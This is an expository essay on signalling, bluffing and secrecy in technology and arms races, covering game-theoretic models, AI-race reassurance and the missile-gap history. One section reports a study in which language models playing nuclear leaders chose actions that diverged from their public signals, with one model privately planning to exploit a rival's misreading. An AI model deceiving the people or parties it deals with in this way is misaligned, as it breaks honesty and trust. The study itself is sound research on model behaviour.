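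Promises can work better because a weak leader is more likely to break them. Suppose a leader announces a release date and would lose 0.4 in trust by missing it. If a strong leader misses the date 5 per cent of the time and a weak one 75 per cent, their expected losses are 0.02 and 0.30. These equal the costs of a demonstration in the bluffing game, so the solution is the same. If the penalty rose above 0.8, a weak leader would expect to lose more than 0.6 and would stop making the promise, while a strong leader would expect to lose only about 0.04.

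Stock markets penalise firms for missing launch dates. Hendricks and Singhal (1997) studied 101 firms that failed to introduce products on time and found that announcing the delay reduced a firm's market value by an average of 5.25 per cent. In the United States, shareholders may also sue over statements that turn out too optimistic.

The reputational penalty for missing an announced date has a drawback when the technology is dangerous, because it gives the leader a reason to cut testing as the date approaches. A promise to release the system only after it passes certain tests would give the leader less reason to do so, but it would also reveal less about when the system will be ready.

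### Reputation and vaporware

In the computer industry, *vaporware* means products that firms announce long before they are ready and sometimes never release. In the 1960s IBM announced its System/360 computers far ahead of their release, and the US Department of Justice accused it of doing so to harm competitors. The economist Franklin Fisher and colleagues later defended such announcements, arguing that a firm that lied would soon lose credibility and sales.

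Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2005), in *Vaporware*, examined when this argument holds. A firm knows whether its next product will be good or poor, and customers must decide whether to wait for it or buy an existing product. The firm always wants them to wait. If it makes only one announcement, it will call even a poor product good, so customers ignore the announcement. But if the firm will later launch a second product, it can lose customers when they discover that it lied about the first.

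Firms in the model differ in how likely they are to develop a good product. More capable firms gain more from having customers' trust next time, because they will probably have a good product to sell. In the informative equilibrium, a firm whose first product is poor admits it if the firm's capability is above a certain level, and lies otherwise.

Suppose that a firm's chance of developing a good product is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and that after developing a poor product, firms with a chance above one half admit it while the rest lie. Customers who hear an honest admission then put the firm's chance of success next time at 67 per cent. If they discover that it lied, they put the chance at 22 per cent. Admitting a failure therefore shows that the firm is capable. Choi and colleagues found that customers are always better off when firms can make announcements, because customers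 allow for the possibility of lies.

Concern for its reputation does not keep a firm honest in its last announcement. In the model, nobody believes the announcement of the second product, because the firm will make no later announcement that it needs people to believe. A competitor that expects one breakthrough to settle a race is in a similar position, so its past honesty is a poor guide to whether it is telling the truth about that breakthrough.

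Early announcements and delays are both common. Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) collected data on 123 important software products announced between 1985 and 1995. Gill reports that 60 per cent came out at least six months after the announcement, and 22 per cent at least a year after. Forty-seven per cent were more than three months late.

A late product does not show that the firm was bluffing. In a 1995 survey by the Standish Group, a research firm, 84 per cent of 8,000 American software projects failed to finish on time, on budget and with every planned feature. Suppose that customers initially put the chance that a firm is bluffing at 20 per cent, that bluffers always miss their dates and that honest firms miss half of theirs. After one missed date, that chance rises only to 33 per cent.

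Some announcements seem to have been aimed at rivals. Gill cites experts who thought that Netscape announced its electronic publishing software early to keep Microsoft out of the market. Microsoft's competitors complained that it announced software it had not yet developed. In the model by Bayus and colleagues, an early launch date can deter a rival by suggesting that the firm's development costs are low. This works only because the model assumes a penalty for missing the date, without which a firm with high costs could announce the same date at no risk.

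Announcements can also affect a rival through its customers. Choi and colleagues cite a study of two competing video disc formats, DVD and DIVX, which found that the early announcement of DIVX slowed the adoption of DVD. A laggard that doubts an announcement may therefore still lose sales to a product that does not yet exist.

Economists disagree about which firms gain most from false announcements. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* (2013) models an established firm that may falsely announce a product to discourage a new competitor when neither is sure how large the market will be. But such an announcement can also persuade the firm's own customers to stop buying its current product. *Vaporware* (2008) finds that this risk makes misleading announcements profitable only for firms with a small market share, and only if the new product is a large enough improvement. This is consistent with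 the bluffing game, in which the competitor with less to lose has more reason to bluff.

### When several audiences are listening

A public claim reaches investors, customers, voters and regulators as well as rivals. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, points out that these audiences can interpret the same signal differently, and recommends asking how hard a signal is to fake and whether competitors have the means to send it. A company's statement of ethical principles, for instance, is evidence of how the company will behave only if companies that make such statements reliably behave differently from those that do not.

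A second audience can make an unproved claim credible. Suppose a laboratory could tell investors that it has made a breakthrough. If they believed it, the extra funding would be worth 0.10 to a laboratory with the breakthrough and 0.04 to one without it, because the latter could do less with the money. In a private meeting, both kinds of laboratory would make the claim, so investors would learn nothing from it.

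Now suppose the claim is public and a close rival would respond by working harder. Either laboratory would lose 0.07 from that response. The successful laboratory would still gain 0.03 overall by making the claim, but the unsuccessful one would lose 0.03. Only the successful one would make the claim, so both audiences could believe it. This depends on the two effects being similar in size. If the loss from the rival's response were less than 0.04, both laboratories would make the claim and nobody could rely on it. If the loss were more than 0.10, neither would make it.

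These figures are invented, but they suggest that a real announcement is more credible if the speaker would have been hurt had one of its audiences believed a lie. An unproved claim of strength deserves little weight when every audience would reward it, for example if investors would put more money into a company they thought was ahead and its rivals would back off.

Governments often want different audiences to believe opposite things. A government may tell voters it has fallen behind to persuade them to pay for new weapons, although it would prefer its rival to think it is ahead. The rival hears the same speeches and has to take into account that they are meant to persuade voters.

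### Free talk between frightened rivals

Cheap talk can make a large difference when rivals arm mainly out of fear. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, two governments simultaneously decide whether to build new weapons. Almost every type of government would prefer that neither built them, but fears being the only one without them. Each knows its own drawbacks to building, including political and moral ones, but not the other's.

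Suppose that the cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, that being unarmed against an armed rival costs 2, and that being the only one with the weapons is worth 0.01. If a government thinks that its rival will build with probability p, it builds when its own cost is below

2p + 0.01(1 − p)

A government with a cost below 0.01 builds regardless of what it expects its rival to do, and there is only a 1 per cent chance that the rival has a cost that low. Because of that chance, any government with a cost below about 0.03 builds as a precaution. The probability that a rival will build is then 3 per cent, so governments with slightly higher costs build too. As each side follows this reasoning, the probability rises to 7, 15, 31 and 62 per cent, and then to 100. An arms race is certain, even though both governments would almost certainly have preferred to avoid it.

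Baliga and Sjöström proved that fear spreads to every type in this way, however small the gain from being the only one armed, whenever

F(c) × L ≥ c, for every possible cost c

F(c) is the probability that a government's cost is below c, and L is the loss from being unarmed against an armed rival. The spread can stop if few enough governments have low costs.

Now let each government say "Dove" or "Hawk" before it decides. No court can enforce what they say, and every government wants its rival to stay unarmed, so it might seem that all of them would say "Dove". But governments with fairly low costs also care a great deal about making the same choice as their rival, and this gives them a reason to speak differently. With the same numbers, the equilibrium is approximately as follows:

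| Type of government | Cost of building | Probability | What it says | What it then does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | Below 0.07 | 7% | Dove | Always builds |
| Fairly tough | 0.07 to 0.19 | 11% | Hawk | Builds unless the rival also says Hawk |
| Normal | Above 0.19 | 81% | Dove | Builds only if the rival says Hawk |

A fairly tough government that says "Hawk" makes its rival more likely to arm, but it always knows what the rival will do and can do the same. A very tough government intends to arm anyway, so it says "Dove" to keep its rival unarmed. Normal governments accept the risk of believing a false "Dove" because very tough governments are rare. The chance that both sides arm falls from 100 per cent to about 21 per cent, and neither arms about 68 per cent of the time.

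The toughest governments therefore send the same message as the most peaceful ones, and Baliga and Sjöström show that this is unavoidable. If every tough government said "Hawk" and every peaceful one said "Dove", an arms race would again be certain. If talk is to prevent some arms races, the most aggressive governments must sometimes arm while a peaceful rival does not.

Baliga and Sjöström illustrate the three strategies with historical cases. They suggest that Britain was a sincere dove in 1912, when it hoped to end the naval race with Germany through friendly talks. Hitler was an insincere dove in 1935, when he signed an agreement limiting the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British. Ronald Reagan began as a hawk towards the Soviet Union but later concluded successful arms control talks. The cases show that leaders have used all three strategies, but are not a test of whether the model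 explains why.

The model applies to a technology race only if most competitors would rather hold back as long as their rivals do. Talk cannot help if each competitor is better off racing whatever its rivals do, as when a small head start brings a decisive advantage. So it matters whether competitors are racing out of fear or for the prize. Their public statements may not settle this, since an aggressive competitor would also claim to be only responding to its rivals.

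In Trager (2010), *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, diplomatic statements that require no sacrifice can also change what an adversary believes about a state's intentions when a threat might provoke a response. The threatened state can stand firm or back down, but it may also seek new allies, build arms or strike first. A state that did not mean its threat would risk these responses for little benefit, so the threat is more believable than an idle boast.

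### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Language models' actions have also not always matched what they announced. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself.

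In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only verbal descriptions of the actions, but the simulation gave each one a score from −95 to 1,000. Payne treated an action as matching its signal if their scores were within 50 points.

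| Model | Action matched signal | Action went further than signal | Action fell short of signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4 was reliable when little was at stake, matching its signal in 84 per cent of its low-level actions, but it went further than it had signalled in 70 per cent of mid-level actions and 60 per cent of high-level ones. In one game, it announced that it would move nuclear weapons forward and then threatened to destroy its rival's cities. Payne also quotes private reasoning in which a model expected its rival to mistake a signal for weakness and planned to exploit the mistake.

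Its rivals could see its recent signals and actions, but did not adapt to the pattern. In the bluffing game, by contrast, the laggard knows exactly how often weak leaders bluff. If real competitors are as slow to learn as these models were, bluffs will work more often than the theory predicts.

GPT-5.2 more often made a threat and then held back. It lost all four of its games against the other models without a deadline but won six of eight with one. In one game with a deadline, it announced a nuclear threat and then launched only a conventional attack. On the next turn, it announced a campaign of nuclear strikes and chose exactly that. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's record of not doing what it said.

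The simulation sometimes replaced an action with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and in this case it turned the strikes into all-out nuclear war. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out attacks happened this way. Gemini was the only model to choose one deliberately.

The models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". Their rivals de-escalated on the next turn after 27 per cent of them. Payne concludes that threats usually failed, but doesn't report how often rivals de-escalated without a threat, so the threats may still have had some effect. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and often did not follow through, while Claude Sonnet 4 made 34 and followed through more reliably. Their success rates were similar, at 27 and 29 per cent. This gives little support to the idea that a record of carrying out threats makes the next one more effective.

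The timing of the signals makes the results harder to interpret as bluffing. Both models chose their signals and actions at the same time, and each saw the other's signal only on the next turn, together with the action. A peaceful signal therefore could not put a rival off guard before the attack it was meant to conceal. It could only affect how the rival judged later signals.

The instructions may also have encouraged aggression. In some scenarios, a leader was told that it would lose its allies if it backed down, and the rules gave territory to whichever side took the more extreme action. The profile of one of the two leaders described him as cunning and unpredictable. The differences between the models are uncertain because there were only 21 games. Newer models may also behave differently.

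The simulation is better evidence about intentions than about capability, because each model received estimates of both sides' forces every turn. To test bluffing about capability, an experiment would need to hide those estimates and let a weak side spend resources to look strong.

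## Hiding strength and deliberate ambiguity between states

Unlike a firm, a state that learns of a rival's lead in a race may demand concessions, threaten the rival or attack it before it finishes. A state that shows its strength can win a better settlement, but it can also reveal what an enemy should prepare for, or prompt the enemy to attack while it still can.

### Why bargaining fails

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives the example of two states dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any division that leaves each more than $30. In general, if p is state A's chance of winning and c_A and c_B are the two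 sides' costs of war as shares of the prize, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between

p − c_A and p + c_B

This *bargaining range* disappears if both sides are too confident. If each is certain of winning, each expects $80 from a war, and no division of $100 satisfies both. But they cannot both be right, and they could find out who is wrong by comparing what they know. Fearon therefore argues that private information can explain a war only if something also stops states from sharing it. The obstacle, he argues, is that each can gain by misrepresenting its strength.

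Suppose A makes B a final offer without knowing how strong B is. War is worth $30 to a weak B, which has an even chance of winning, and $60 to a strong B, which has an 80 per cent chance. If A offers $60, B always accepts and A keeps $40. If A offers $30, it keeps $70 when B is weak, but a strong B fights, and A's expected gain from that war is zero. If A thinks the chance that B is strong is below 3/7, or about 43 per cent, it does better to make the low offer and knowingly accept some risk of war in return for a better deal.

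A strong B would like to warn A, but a weak B could gain $30 by giving the same warning, so A ignores it. Fearon proves that announcements that carry no penalty for bluffing generally leave both A's demand and the risk of war unchanged in this kind of bargaining. In July 1914, German leaders gave little weight to Russia's warnings that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, because they expected Russia to bluster whether or not it intended to fight.

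Proof of strength would be more persuasive, but it may show an enemy how to respond. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew more about how its own army had improved. Russia refused to compromise because it did not think Japan would dare to fight. Japan might have changed Russian minds by explaining how it planned to win, but doing so would have made the plan less likely to work.

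### Arming in secret

In that bargaining example, chance determined B's strength, but states can also create the uncertainty themselves. In Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, two states start with no private information, choose how much to arm, and then bargain. Across a large class of such models, each state has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about its forces, even though this creates a risk of war.

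A simplified version, in which only B can arm, shows how this happens. Suppose B starts weak and can secretly become strong by spending $10 on weapons. If A were sure that B had armed, it would offer $60, and B would do better to save the $10 and accept the offer unarmed. If A were sure that B had not armed, it would offer $30, and B would do better to arm and fight, which would leave it with $60 − $10 = $50. B would prove A wrong in either case, so B has to be unpredictable.

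In equilibrium, B arms 3/7 of the time, which makes A indifferent between the two offers. A makes the low offer a third of the time, which makes B indifferent between arming and not arming. War follows when B has armed and A makes the low offer, which happens with probability 3/7 × 1/3, or about 14 per cent.

If B could arm only in the open, it would always do so, A would always offer $60, and there would be no war. The expected payoffs would be $40 for A and $50 for B, the same as with secrecy, because what B saves on weapons under secrecy equals what the occasional war destroys. But when B can arm in secret, it can't secure peace by promising to arm, since it would be tempted to keep the money instead. Meirowitz and Sartori argue that incentives like these help explain why states spend so much on military secrecy and so often disagree about who is stronger.

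### Feigning weakness

A state that is already strong may also pretend to be weak. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2009) starts from a trade-off between bargaining and fighting. A strong state gets a better settlement if its rival knows it is strong, but does better in a war if its rival expects a weak opponent and fails to prepare.

In his model, one state demands a share of a prize worth 1. The rival accepts or goes to war, and if it goes to war it first decides whether to mobilise extra forces. Suppose that war costs each side 0.05, that mobilising costs the rival another 0.15, and that these are the demanding state's chances of winning:

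| Type of state | Rival does not mobilise | Rival mobilises |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak** | 30% | 20% |
| **Strong** | 90% | 60% |

The rival is better off mobilising only if it faces a strong state, so it mobilises when it thinks the chance of this is above 25 per cent. Its initial estimate is 50 per cent, which it revises when it hears the demand.

Slantchev's formulas give an equilibrium in which a weak state always demands half the prize. A strong state demands 80 per cent of it two thirds of the time and otherwise also demands half. After a demand for half, the rival's estimate of the chance that the state is strong falls to exactly 25 per cent, and it does not mobilise. In one version of this equilibrium, the rival rejects a demand for half 40 per cent of the time and a demand for 80 per cent 64 per cent of the time.

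The strong state expects 0.64 from either demand. After the large demand, it gets 0.8 if the rival accepts and 0.55 from a war against a mobilised rival. After the modest demand, it gets 0.5 if the rival accepts and 0.85 from a war against an unprepared rival. The strong state would do better fighting even a mobilised rival than having its modest demand accepted, so it makes that demand only to lure the rival into rejecting it and going to war.

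Greater rewards for surprise make strong states feign weakness less often. If a strong state were certain to beat an unprepared rival, the rival would mobilise at a lower level of suspicion, and the strong state would feign weakness 20 per cent of the time instead of 33 per cent.

Slantchev's main case is China's entry into the Korean War. In the autumn of 1950, the United States was deciding whether to advance into North Korea, and took the lack of visible Chinese preparations as a sign that China would not intervene in force. In late November, American commanders estimated they faced at most about 70,000 Chinese troops. They actually faced more than 300,000, who had marched over mountain roads and hidden during the day. Officers could shoot any soldier who moved when aircraft appeared. The Chinese then defeated an offensive that the American commander, Douglas MacArthur, had expected to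 end the war by Christmas.

An open Chinese deployment might have deterred the advance, but it would have exposed the troops to air attack and given the Americans time to send more forces. The model explains why a government that wanted to prevent a war might still give up that chance. Some historians think that China wanted to fight, in which case the model isn't needed to explain its secrecy.

In the earlier bluffing game, a leader that held no demonstration revealed that it was weak. When a strong leader could gain from surprise, rivals cannot safely infer weakness from the lack of a demonstration. Slantchev adds that democracies may be at a disadvantage in a crisis because they find it harder to conceal their resolve.

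### Refusing inspection

Unravelling suggests that a state with weapons would let inspectors see them, so a refusal would mean it had none. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, show why a state may refuse whether or not it has weapons.

In one model, a big power must decide whether to attack a small power that may have advanced weapons. The small power's government is usually normal but occasionally "crazy", the model's term for a type that might share its weapons with terrorists. Inspectors can establish whether the weapons exist, but not which type of government has them.

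The following numbers are invented to fit the model. The big power's gain from attacking an unarmed small power is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, and only the big power knows it. If the small power is armed, that gain falls by 0.7. If the big power does not attack an armed small power, it loses 0.1 when the small power's government is normal and 1.1 when that government is crazy. The big power initially sees a 10 per cent chance that the government is crazy. The small power loses 1 if it is attacked while unarmed and 0.2 if it is attacked while armed. A weapons programme reduces the small power's payoff by 0.27 and succeeds 80 per cent of the time.

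Half of all big powers are then *doves*, which would lose by attacking an unarmed country. A quarter are *hawks*, which would attack even an armed one. The other quarter are *opportunists*, which attack only if they think the small power is probably unarmed. The chance of an attack depends on what the big power believes:

| Big power's belief about the small power | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|
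| It is certainly unarmed | 50% |
| It is certainly armed, with a 10% chance of being crazy | 25% |
| It is certainly armed and crazy | 70% |
| It refuses inspection, as expected, and may be armed | 42% |

A small power that is unarmed refuses inspection because proving this would raise the chance of an attack from 42 to 50 per cent. Baliga and Sjöström call the protection it gets from possibly being armed *deterrence by doubt*.

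An armed small power refuses inspections for a different reason. If small powers normally refuse, the big power has to work out why this one agreed. A crazy government values its weapons more in peacetime and gains more from avoiding an attack, so it is more likely to risk revealing them. The big power therefore concludes that the government is crazy, and the chance of an attack rises to 70 per cent. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that Israel's ambiguity about nuclear weapons protects it from sanctions as well as deterring attack, while Iraq in the late 1990s used ambiguity without having the weapons.

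Armed states refuse inspection only if the big power would rather attack than leave weapons with a crazy government. If even crazy governments could deter it by displaying their weapons, every armed state would reveal them, and silence would again suggest weakness. The outcome also depends on expectations, because the model has another equilibrium in which armed states always allow inspection, so allowing it does not make them look crazy.

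In this example, inspections encourage the small power to arm, contrary to the usual argument for them. When it cannot hide what it has, a successful programme cuts the chance of an attack from 50 to 25 per cent, so it always tries to arm and succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Under ambiguity, weapons reduce the damage from an attack but do not make one less likely, because nobody can see them. A normal government then starts a programme only 44 per cent of the time, and the chance that the small power is armed falls to 39 per cent.

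Every type of big power prefers ambiguity here, even opportunists, who can no longer check whether the small power is armed before attacking. If inspections are almost no burden to the small power, it does slightly worse under ambiguity than under full disclosure, because some opportunists attack without realising it is armed.

The result depends on the cost of the weapons programme. When the cost is above about 0.29, a normal government that cannot hide its weapons does not build them, so inspections work as their supporters hope. Between about 0.26 and 0.29, all big powers prefer ambiguity. Below about 0.26, some opportunists prefer inspections, because ambiguity no longer prevents enough arming to make up for the lost information.

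When the cost is between about 0.21 and 0.26, cheap talk can separate these opportunists from the rest. The opportunists demand inspections, although they know this makes the small power more likely to arm. Hawks and doves both send a conciliatory message, since neither would use the information and both want the small power to stay unarmed. The most aggressive and most peaceful governments also send the same message in Baliga and Sjöström's earlier model of frightened rivals.

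The argument holds only if the big power cannot credibly promise not to attack a country that inspectors have found to be unarmed. If it could, an unarmed state would have no reason to hide that it is unarmed.

### Striking before a rival finishes

A leader's promises about its future behaviour also matter in *preventive war*, where a state attacks now because it expects to be weaker later. Fearon points out that an expected shift in power does not by itself explain such a war, because the rising state could offer concessions. War can still follow because the rising state cannot commit itself to keep making them.

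Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 every year, and each values next year's share at 0.9 of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 10. The leader in their technology race would have a 40 per cent chance of winning a war today and a 60 per cent chance next year, once its technology is ready. War would reduce the laggard's payoff by 2.

If the laggard attacks now, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4. If it waits, the leader can offer it at most the whole of this year's prize, worth 1. From next year, the leader will be strong enough to demand 0.8 every year, which leaves the laggard with 0.2 a year, worth 1.8 today. Waiting is worth at most 2.8, so the laggard attacks. Both would be better off if the leader could commit to demanding less later, but no court can enforce such a promise.

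With the leader's chance of winning written p₁ today and p₂ next year, the discount factor δ and the laggard's cost of war c, Fearon's condition for an attack is

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

In this example, concessions can prevent war only if the leader's chance of winning will rise from 40 per cent to no more than about 47.

In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2013) argue that most large and rapid shifts in power result from deliberate military investment, which a state can choose not to make. If the investment is perfectly visible, the threat of preventive war deters it and there is peace. If a state can hide the investment, it may hope to present its rival with a finished weapon. But the rival knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence of the investment.

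Bayes' rule shows how weak that evidence can be. Suppose the laggard loses 2 by striking and 10 by letting a secret programme succeed. If a strike would certainly stop the programme, it is worthwhile whenever the programme is more than 20 per cent likely to exist. Suppose the laggard's initial estimate is 10 per cent, and its intelligence service raises an alarm 80 per cent of the time when there is a programme and 20 per cent of the time when there is none. After an alarm, the laggard's estimate rises to about 31 per cent, so it strikes even though there is probably no programme to destroy. If it lost less by striking, it would act on even weaker evidence.

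A boast can have the same effect as an alarm. Suppose a leader close to finishing would say so 60 per cent of the time, and a leader that was not close would make the same claim 20 per cent of the time to impress its investors or voters. Hearing the claim raises the laggard's estimate that the leader is close from 10 to 25 per cent. The claim is probably false, but the laggard still has reason to attack. In the bluffing game, the worst outcome for a bluffer was that the laggard would race anyway, but where the laggard can use force, a bluffer risks a war over a capability it does not have.

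The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two explanations to artificial intelligence and argues that they create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. It puts more weight on the commitment problem than on private information. Better intelligence about a rival's progress would not remove that risk, since the laggard in the example with yearly prizes attacked even though it had complete information.

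### When revealing a weapon spoils it

A state with a new secret weapon has to decide whether the deterrence gained by revealing it is worth the loss of surprise. Suppose that a war would cause the state a loss of 50, which the weapon would reduce to 20 if the rival had not prepared for it. The chance of war is 10 per cent if the weapon stays secret and 6 per cent if the rival learns of it. Keeping the secret gives an expected loss of 0.10 × 20 = 2. Revealing the weapon lowers this to 0.06 × 20 = 1.2 if the rival cannot counter it, but raises it to 0.06 × 50 = 3 if the rival can make it useless, even if the chance of war stays at 6 per cent. With these numbers, the state should reveal the weapon only if countermeasures would remove less than about 44 per cent of its value.

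A weapon that depends on a flaw the rival could repair is a poor deterrent, because describing the flaw helps the rival fix it. States have more reason to display weapons that still work after the rival has studied them.

In *Selective Disclosure*, the American defence analyst Mahnken (2020) distinguishes three ways of handling a new capability. A standard programme is public from the start, which gives rivals years to prepare. A classified programme delays their response, but rivals who do not know about the weapon may be overconfident and more willing to fight. With selective disclosure, a state reveals something at a chosen moment to provoke a particular response.

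Besides the speed and cost of countermeasures, Mahnken says a government should consider how much the rival thinks the capability matters, how the rival's bureaucracy is likely to react, and how quickly the government itself could take the next step. A state with a successor already in development loses less when a rival learns to counter the current model.

Some of the disclosures Mahnken proposes are meant to make a rival spend money on defences it does not need. The United States could reveal a project it had abandoned as a dead end, or hint at a breakthrough that did not exist. He also warns that China and Russia may exaggerate their own capabilities for the same purpose.

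Such bluffs make most sense when the rival's likely response is harmless, such as building unnecessary air defences. They are much more dangerous if the rival might respond by rushing to copy the supposed breakthrough with less care, or by attacking before it is ready. Mahnken does not test how often selective disclosure has worked, and calls for detailed historical studies. He also expects selective disclosure to be difficult, because the many agencies involved in a weapons programme have different interests and the government must know its rival well.

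### Signalling restraint

A leading state could make an attack less likely by convincing its rivals that it would not abuse its lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might do this if it seemed likely to develop powerful AI well before its adversaries. The paper focuses on the fear that the United States would use a decisive advantage to threaten another country's survival. Patell and Guest think such an advantage may not be possible, but a rival that believed it was might still attack.

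Their model has three stages:

1. Chance makes the leader restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. It then chooses a signal of size m.
2. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack. A war costs each side c and ends the game.
3. If there was no war, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Doing so is worth V_D to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one, and costs the rival V_B, which is more than c.

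If the leader does not exploit its advantage, both sides get 0, apart from any cost of the signal. Patell and Guest compare four kinds of signal, which differ in when the leader pays:

| Signal | When the leader pays m | Can it prevent exploitation? |
|---|---|---|
| **Tying hands** | Only if it exploits its advantage | Yes, if m is at least V_D |
| **Sunk cost** | At once, whatever it does later | No |
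| **Instalment cost** | Later, whatever it does | No |
| **Reducible cost** | At once, with a refund if it shows restraint | Yes, if m is at least V_D |

Suppose c = 2, V_D = 5 and V_B = 10. A restrained leader would spend up to 2 on a sunk cost to avoid a war. An aggressive leader would spend up to 7, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to exploit its advantage. It will therefore match anything a restrained leader is willing to spend, so the rival learns nothing from the spending.

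A penalty of at least 5 for breaking the promise leaves even an aggressive leader with no reason to exploit its advantage. Both types agree to the penalty, so the rival still does not know which type it faces, but it no longer needs to know in order to trust the promise.

A signal could reveal the leader's type only in the unusual case where an aggressive leader prefers an immediate war to holding an advantage it cannot use, perhaps because it fears that the rival will catch up. With these numbers, leaving the advantage unused would have to lower the leader's payoff by at least 2, and the penalty would have to be at least 7.

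The main practical difficulty is finding a penalty that still matters to a country with overwhelming power. Voters may not punish their government for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries may no longer be able to punish it. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. But the amount at stake might have to be enormous, and a powerful enough country might take the chips back by force.

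A more ambitious approach would make abuse impossible, for example by building AI systems that could not help attack another country's sovereignty. The rival would need to verify how the known systems behaved and that no secret ones existed. Patell and Guest consider both difficult. The technology for checking known systems is at an early stage, and ruling out secret ones might require intrusive measures, such as tracking large amounts of computing power inside the United States.

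Intentions can also change. Patell and Guest calculate that if a restrained leader may become aggressive with probability p before it gains its advantage, the rival refrains from attacking only if

p ≤ c/V_B

which is 20 per cent in this example. They present this as a threat to the tying-hands solution. But a penalty of at least V_D would restrain the leader even after such a change, so the condition matters only if the penalty is smaller, or if a later government would value dominance more than V_D.

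The same threshold shows why uncertainty makes reassurance easier. Suppose the rival thinks the leader has a 50 per cent chance of gaining a decisive advantage and, if it does, a 30 per cent chance of exploiting it. The combined risk is 15 per cent, so the rival does not attack. If the leader then persuades the rival that success is 90 per cent likely, the risk rises to 27 per cent and an attack becomes worthwhile. To announce its progress safely, the leader would also have to persuade the rival that it is no more than about 22 per cent likely to exploit an advantage.

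Rivals can take restraint measures as a sign that a leader is close to success. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for AI-derived weapons might be taken as evidence that such weapons are coming, and so intensify the race or provoke an attack. They judge that the benefits of tighter oversight of secret programmes that develop such weapons would probably outweigh this risk, because the change would be only weak evidence that a decisive advantage was coming. A leader could reduce the danger further by adopting such rules before its rivals have other reasons to think it is close to success.

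## Historical cases: the missile gap, Sputnik and secret weapons programmes

In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was about to gain a large lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry nuclear warheads. This supposed lead became known as the *missile gap*. The United States was actually ahead by 1961, and probably from 1959. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the mistaken belief, so this is a rare case where historians can compare a bluff about capability with what the other side's officials wrote at the time.

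### What Khrushchev claimed

Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of CIA histories and documents, dates the first Soviet exaggerations to January 1957. But the most important Soviet announcements that year were true. On 26 August the Soviet news agency reported a successful ICBM test, and two days later an American U-2 spy plane photographed the launch site. On 4 October a rocket of the same type put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit.

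Khrushchev then claimed much more, telling an American reporter that nothing could stop Soviet missiles and proposing a rocket contest "just like a rifle-shooting match", according to Time. In February 1959 he announced that mass production of ICBMs had begun. He also boasted that the Soviet Union was turning out missiles "like sausages", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

The rocket flew well but made a poor weapon. It weighed about 230 tonnes, needed enormous launch facilities, and used a fuel that crews could not leave in its tanks for long. In memoirs excerpted in Time's *On Soviet Missile Development*, Khrushchev recalled fearing that an enemy would spot the launch pad and destroy the rocket before take-off. The Soviet Union deployed only a handful while its engineers worked on smaller missiles. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States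 and Britain, reported that the missile gap was a hoax, but warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles.

### What American officials believed

In November 1957, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, traces this number to an earlier mistake about bombers. At a Moscow air show in 1955, American observers counted 28 long-range bombers, and Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviet Union had about twice as many. Forecasts soon rose to 500 bombers. CIA economists then noticed from the tail numbers that the factory built bombers in batches of five, not the batches of ten on which the forecast was based. According to Kaplan, the Air Force dropped the bombers from its forecast but kept the number 500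 for missiles.

Another reason for doubt was that the Soviet Union had fired only six ICBMs by the summer of 1958. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made the American Atlas missile, knew that a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready for use. He argued that the CIA must have missed most of the Soviet tests. The agencies searched for any missed tests and found none, and over the following months the CIA concluded instead that its forecast was wrong.

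By August 1960 the agencies disagreed so widely that their joint estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, set out three separate forecasts. A CIA memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), lists what each agency had expected by the following summer. The table compares those forecasts with a new joint estimate in September 1961 and with the CIA's later count of Soviet ICBM launchers:

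| Source of the figure | Launchers in mid-1961 | Launchers in mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, August 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, August 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, August 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 (in September) | 75–125 |
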